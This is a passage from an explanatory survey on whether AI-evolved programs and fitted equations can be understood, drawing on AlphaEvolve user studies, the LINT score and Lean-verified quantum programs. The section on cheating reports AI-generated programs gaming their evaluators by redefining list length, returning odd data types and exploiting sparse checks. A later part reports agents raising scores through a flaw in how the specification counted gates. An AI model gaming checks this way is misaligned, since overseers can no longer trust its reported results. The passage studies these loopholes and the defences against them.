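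uDSR came first with an overall score of 5.75. QLattice, which samples equations from probabilities it updates as it goes, was second with 5.21. PySR was sixth with 4.17, and the transformer E2E was last with 2.72. One of uDSR's equations was a plausible weighted sum with a single term that combined two inputs.

These scores are a poor guide to which equations Majumder trusted, because each is the harmonic mean of accuracy, simplicity and trust. Some scores exceed 5, the highest possible rating, so de França and colleagues must have converted the ratings to another scale first, probably ranks. They do not list the ratings separately.

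Trust is also different from understanding. Majumder saw each program's name, R², simplicity score and graphs of its predictions next to the equation. A person could trust an equation because the graph looks right, without following the equation. Asking the expert to work out what the equation predicts in new circumstances, or where it will fail, would test legibility more directly.

The ratings also came from only one person. De França and colleagues acknowledge that even an expert must first decide what counts as interpretable, and that this standard may shift from one equation to the next. Comparing equations in pairs would help, but eight programs with three equations each would give 276 pairs. Adding a program released later would also require an expert to repeat the exercise.

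Matsubara and colleagues' study, described earlier, had a larger group of 23 researchers and doctoral students. The participants rated how close equations were to the true ones, so their ratings do not show whether they could have used or explained the equations.

### What mathematicians learned from evolved code

The evidence on programs is more encouraging, though it consists of individual successes. In the best-known case, the FunSearch team noticed a rotational symmetry in their code for the cap set problem.

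Finding this symmetry was useful because it shrinks the search. The symmetry rotates coordinates within groups of three, and there are 27 possible triples of 0s, 1s and 2s. Rotation turns (0, 1, 2) into (1, 2, 0) and then (2, 0, 1), so these three form one family, and the 27 triples form only 11 families. Twelve dimensions contain four groups, so the 531,441 vectors form 11⁴ = 14,641 families. A search for symmetric sets accepts or rejects a whole family at a time, so it has about 36 times fewer choices to make, and the reduction grows with dimension. The team could use the symmetry once they saw it in the code, without knowing why the best sets had it.

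AlphaEvolve's Kakeya sets are even easier to study, because the program amounts to a formula. The aim is to fit a line in every direction into as few points as possible. The space here is a cube of p × p × p points, where p is a prime number and arithmetic wraps round at p. Georgiev and colleagues print a construction that works whenever p is one more than a multiple of 4. Most of it, after some rearrangement, consists of the points (x, y, z) for which

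x² + y + g + z and x² + y + g − z

are both squares, where g = (p − 1)/4 and 0 counts as a square. In this arithmetic about half of all numbers are squares, so about a quarter of the points qualify. This explains the first term in the size of the whole set:

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

For p = 5 the formula gives 53 of the 125 points, and a patient reader can confirm this by listing them.

The four-dimensional version was harder. Google's Deep Think system produced a proof involving elliptic curves, and the mathematicians had to check it by hand because AlphaProof could not handle it. They also found that the construction was identical to a published one, apart from a three-dimensional slice of the space and some trivial changes of variable. Reading the output therefore let them judge how much of it was new, which they could not have done from the score.

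In another case, mathematicians understood an output by replacing most of it. A Nikodym set, which is related to a Kakeya set, is one where every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve built a Nikodym set from complicated surfaces that even Deep Think struggled to analyse. The mathematicians started from this construction, switched to simpler surfaces and added ideas from probability. This gave them a smaller set, and a bound for every dimension from three upwards that improved on the best known construction. Terence Tao wrote a separate paper about the result.

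Programs from AlphaEvolve's search mode have been much less informative. One problem that Georgiev and colleagues tackled this way can be put in terms of chance. Choose a probability distribution for a number between −¼ and ¼, draw two numbers from it and add them. How low can the peak of the sum's distribution be? If every number is equally likely, the peak is 2. The distribution

f(x) = 1/√(2x + ½)

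lowers the peak to π/2, or about 1.571, and mathematicians once conjectured that nothing could do better. One can see why it works so well: the distribution of the sum is perfectly flat over half of its range. But a numerical search later reached 1.50992 with a function made of many flat steps, and AlphaEvolve's search programs went lower still. A long list of step heights offers no explanation like the one for the simple formula, and a program that adjusts a function until the peak falls explains only how to look for one.

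Most of these readers were specialists, and Georgiev and colleagues were testing a system that some of them had helped build. Their examples show that people can learn from evolved code, but not how often an ordinary user would.

### How other mathematicians judged AlphaEvolve's programs

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes a study closer to ordinary use. Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve to 11 outside mathematicians for three months. The mathematicians were faculty members and senior researchers at US and European universities, working in combinatorics, geometry and probability. Some were skilled Python programmers and others rarely wrote code. Together they ran more than 2,300 experiments, and the work led to several published papers.

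The participants seldom judged a result by reading the program. A single experiment could produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. They first looked at the graph of the best score to see whether the score was still improving substantially or only by amounts that chance could explain. Then they looked at the object the program had constructed, such as a set of points, and at pictures of it. Short summaries written by a language model helped them decide which programs to examine more closely, though Bäuerle and colleagues call the summaries vague.

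A mathematician who studies arrangements of points can often recognise a pattern in a picture immediately, but might find it hard to spot in a thousand lines of Python. One participant said they would never have got anywhere without the system to write the code. For such a user, even a well-written Python program is a poor way to explain mathematics.

Some participants did want to understand the method. One could not tell whether a good result was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy". Another kept an experiment running, hoping that simpler solutions would emerge. When one branch of the search kept producing good results, a participant tried to work out the idea behind it so they could use it elsewhere.

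The study recorded what people did and said but did not test whether their conclusions about the programs were correct. Bäuerle and colleagues also designed the interface they were evaluating, which put scores and pictures ahead of code. Participants might have read more of the code with a different interface.

### Programs that raise the score by cheating

Reading the code should be most valuable when a program has found a loophole. Loopholes were a frequent problem in the study, and one participant said that often, when an experiment seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating". One participant described a program that defined its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. If the evaluator measures success by counting the items in a list, such a program can report any number. Another trick was to return an unexpected type of data that the evaluator treated as a high score.

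Anyone who read the redefinition of length would probably see the trick at once, but they would have to be looking for it and find that line among a thousand others. Participants also had other ways to catch cheats. Before each experiment, a language model checked the set-up for known loopholes, and participants could try the evaluator on a small test. Some added a second score, such as the best result with no broken rules, and others inspected the constructed object. Bäuerle and colleagues do not count how many cheats each method caught, so we can't tell from the study whether reading the code caught more than the other checks.

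Some loopholes leave no trace in the program at all. Georgiev and colleagues describe evaluators that tested a condition at a limited number of points when it was supposed to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function

x² − 0.3x + 0.02

passes every check, because it is zero at 0.1 and 0.2 and positive at all the other points. At 0.15 it is −0.0025. The code for this function looks entirely innocent, and a reader would have to study the evaluator to find the mistake.

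This is a good reason to read the evaluator first. It is usually shorter than the evolved program, it stays the same for the whole search, and a fault in it affects every candidate. Reading one winning program can expose the loophole it used, but the next program may use a different one.

### Can a language model explain the program?

Tests with human programmers are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, introduced one called the LINT score. It treats a program as interpretable if someone who has heard an explanation of it could write it again:

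1. A language model reads the program and explains it in ordinary language.
2. A second copy checks that the explanation contains no programming jargon. If it does, the first copy tries again.
3. A third copy, which has not seen the program, writes a new one from the explanation. It does this five times.
4. The score is the similarity between the behaviour of the original and that of the best of the five, from 0 to 1.

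The ban on jargon and line-by-line description is essential because, as Bashir and colleagues point out, the model could otherwise "explain" a neural network by listing its weights, which would produce a perfect copy.

Bashir and colleagues tested the score on programs they had reason to think were hard to understand. One set had ten small C programs, for tasks such as sorting and computing factorials, along with deliberately baffling versions that had won the International Obfuscated C Code Contest. The other set had 30 programs for playing MicroRTS, a simple war game, 20 written by a computer and ten by people. They added 10 or 23 useless lines to each of the computer's programs and 38 or 71 to each of the human ones. The scores, which came from GPT-4, consistently fell as the programs became more obscure.

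The lines added in the second test were like bloat, the inactive branches and statements that evolution leaves behind. They had no effect on play but made the programs harder to explain, so removing dead code may help even when the score stays the same.

LINT has gaps as a measure of legibility, though. Nobody checked the scores against human readers. LINT also tests whether a reader can say *what* a program does, but hardly tests whether they can say *why* it works. The prompt allows the explanation to include numbers, so a model could explain that an annealing program multiplies the temperature by 0.99992 at each step, and the second program would then behave just like the first. The score would be high even if neither model could explain why 0.99992 works better than 0.999.

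Taking the best of five attempts is generous too. If a single attempt reproduces the program 30% of the time, at least one of five will do so 83% of the time. Programs can also behave similarly while following different strategies. Many of the actions in MicroRTS are workers gathering resources, so a program that copied only the gathering could match a large share of the original's moves. For this reason, Bashir and colleagues used two further measures of similarity, one based on who won and the other on what each player built.

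The score also depends on the model's abilities. GPT-4 might correctly interpret a strategy that would puzzle a beginner, or fail on an unusual programming language that some programmers know well. A stronger model would probably give the same programs higher scores, even though people would find them no easier to understand. Bashir and colleagues consider user studies the gold standard. They warn against using LINT as a target for the search, because the search might then produce programs that only language models can easily pass on.

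Simpler measures miss even more. Renaming every variable in a program, so that "cooling_rate" became "x7", would not change its Halstead effort, the measure Kasenberg and colleagues used for their cognitive models. Neither would adding a misleading comment. Halstead effort can show that one version of a program is leaner than another, but a lean program can still be hard to understand.

### Is readable code useful if nobody knows why it works?

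Supporters of readable outputs can argue that people understand them well enough to repair and debug them. Grundner and colleagues repaired their cloud-cover equation, and Google chose its scheduling rule partly because engineers could debug it. Neither task required a theory of why the formula was the best one available. People maintain ordinary software the same way, often knowing what a line does without knowing why a former colleague chose a particular number in it.

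Critics can reply that evolved programs tend to accumulate such numbers. In the searches that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded on mathematical problems, the number of constants grew faster than the number of lines of code. A reader can see and change each constant but has to rerun the program to find out what the change does, which is how people study a black-box model. The objection is especially serious in mathematics, where the purpose is often to learn why something is true. Bäuerle and colleagues write that an opaque 1,000-line program "answers a query without advancing mathematical understanding".

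The critics are right about explanation, but they overstate the likeness to a neural network. Constants in code usually have names and fixed places, so someone who finds "cooling_rate" knows which part of the program it affects and can test that part alone. Network weights have no such labels. The supporters' case also has a weakness, because readable code protects people only if someone inspects it, and the mathematicians in the user study mostly looked at something other than their readable programs.

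Researchers could fairly easily measure how much readability helps in practice. They could plant the same fault in an evolved program and in a network trained for the same task, then time how long engineers take to find and fix it in each. The examples of successful repair come from short equations and rules, so they are weak evidence about thousand-line programs.

### Proof as a substitute for understanding

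If a program is too long to understand, a proof might guarantee that it works. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) uses proofs to check algorithms for quantum computers. The machines that could run these algorithms do not exist yet, and an ordinary computer can simulate only small or restricted cases, so an evaluator that runs each candidate, as AlphaEvolve's does, could not check most of them.

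The researchers first write a specification in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. It states what the program must do and how to count its cost, and leaves blanks for the program and the proofs. Teams of Gemini 4 agents then fill in the blanks. The proofs use a method called Hoare logic, which describes a program by a condition that holds before it runs and another that holds afterwards. A simple example is

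{x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1}

To prove this, one works backward from the end. For x to be at least 1 after the step, x must have been at least 0 before. Longer programs need the same reasoning for each step in turn. In a quantum program, a condition can hold to any degree from 0 to 1, and the proof shows that the final condition holds at least as strongly as the initial one did.

A separate verifier then checks every submission to confirm that the agents have not altered the theorems or definitions, and that the proof relies only on Lean's standard axioms. People can therefore know that the program meets its specification without reading the program or the proof, and have to review only the specification.

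The table gives results for four tasks. Cost is the number of quantum bits, or qubits, multiplied by the number of T gates, a resource-intensive type of operation.

| Task | Reduction in cost | A main source of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the arcsine function | Over 290 times | Search on circuits that ordinary computers could test, then a cheaper table lookup |
| How fusion fuel slows a particle | 11.8 times | Handling the electrons' interactions on a grid of positions |
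| A light-driven chemical reaction | 8.2 times | Copying particles' coordinates instead of moving them back and forth |
| An enzyme that breaks down medicines | 2.5 times | Giving each term of the calculation its own qubit |

The last column shows that the researchers still came to understand the programs that had been proved correct. Written out in full, one run of the fusion circuit would contain about 100 billion T gates, which nobody could read. Yet Shirobokov and colleagues can explain nearly all of its improvement. The program works on a grid, so it can use the rule that at most two electrons can share a position. This cuts the number of steps by a factor of 12.8, though each step needs 1.42 times as many T gates. The program also uses 4,338 qubits instead of 5,650. Multiplied together, these changes give a reduction of about 11.7 times, close to the measured 11.8. The researchers also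 traced the main idea in the enzyme program to a suggestion in an earlier paper.

However, a proof is only useful if its specification is right. Some agents improved their official score by exploiting how the specification counted one type of gate, without improving the circuit. The results were worthless even though the proofs were valid, so the specification had to change. A faulty evaluator creates the same problem. With proofs, people can check one carefully written specification instead of thousands of programs, but checking it takes expertise.

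The specification also limits which shortcuts a program can use. For the fusion task, the program had to be correct only for states that real electrons can be in, and the grid method takes advantage of this. For the chemical reaction, the researchers wanted to match earlier work, so they required correct results for every state, including impossible ones, which rules out shortcuts that depend on the physics.

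Translation is another weak point. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), cited in *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026), argues that a proof can be wrong even if Lean accepts an AI system's translation of it. Lean checks the translated statement, and people still have to decide whether it means what they intended.

Proof can therefore replace understanding only where someone can state the goal completely in mathematics, as they can for a quantum circuit or a multiplication scheme. An equation fitted to data has no such specification, because its purpose is to describe the world. One could prove in Lean that the tanh formula for planetary orbits never gives a period above about 37 years, but it takes an observation of Uranus to show that the formula is wrong.
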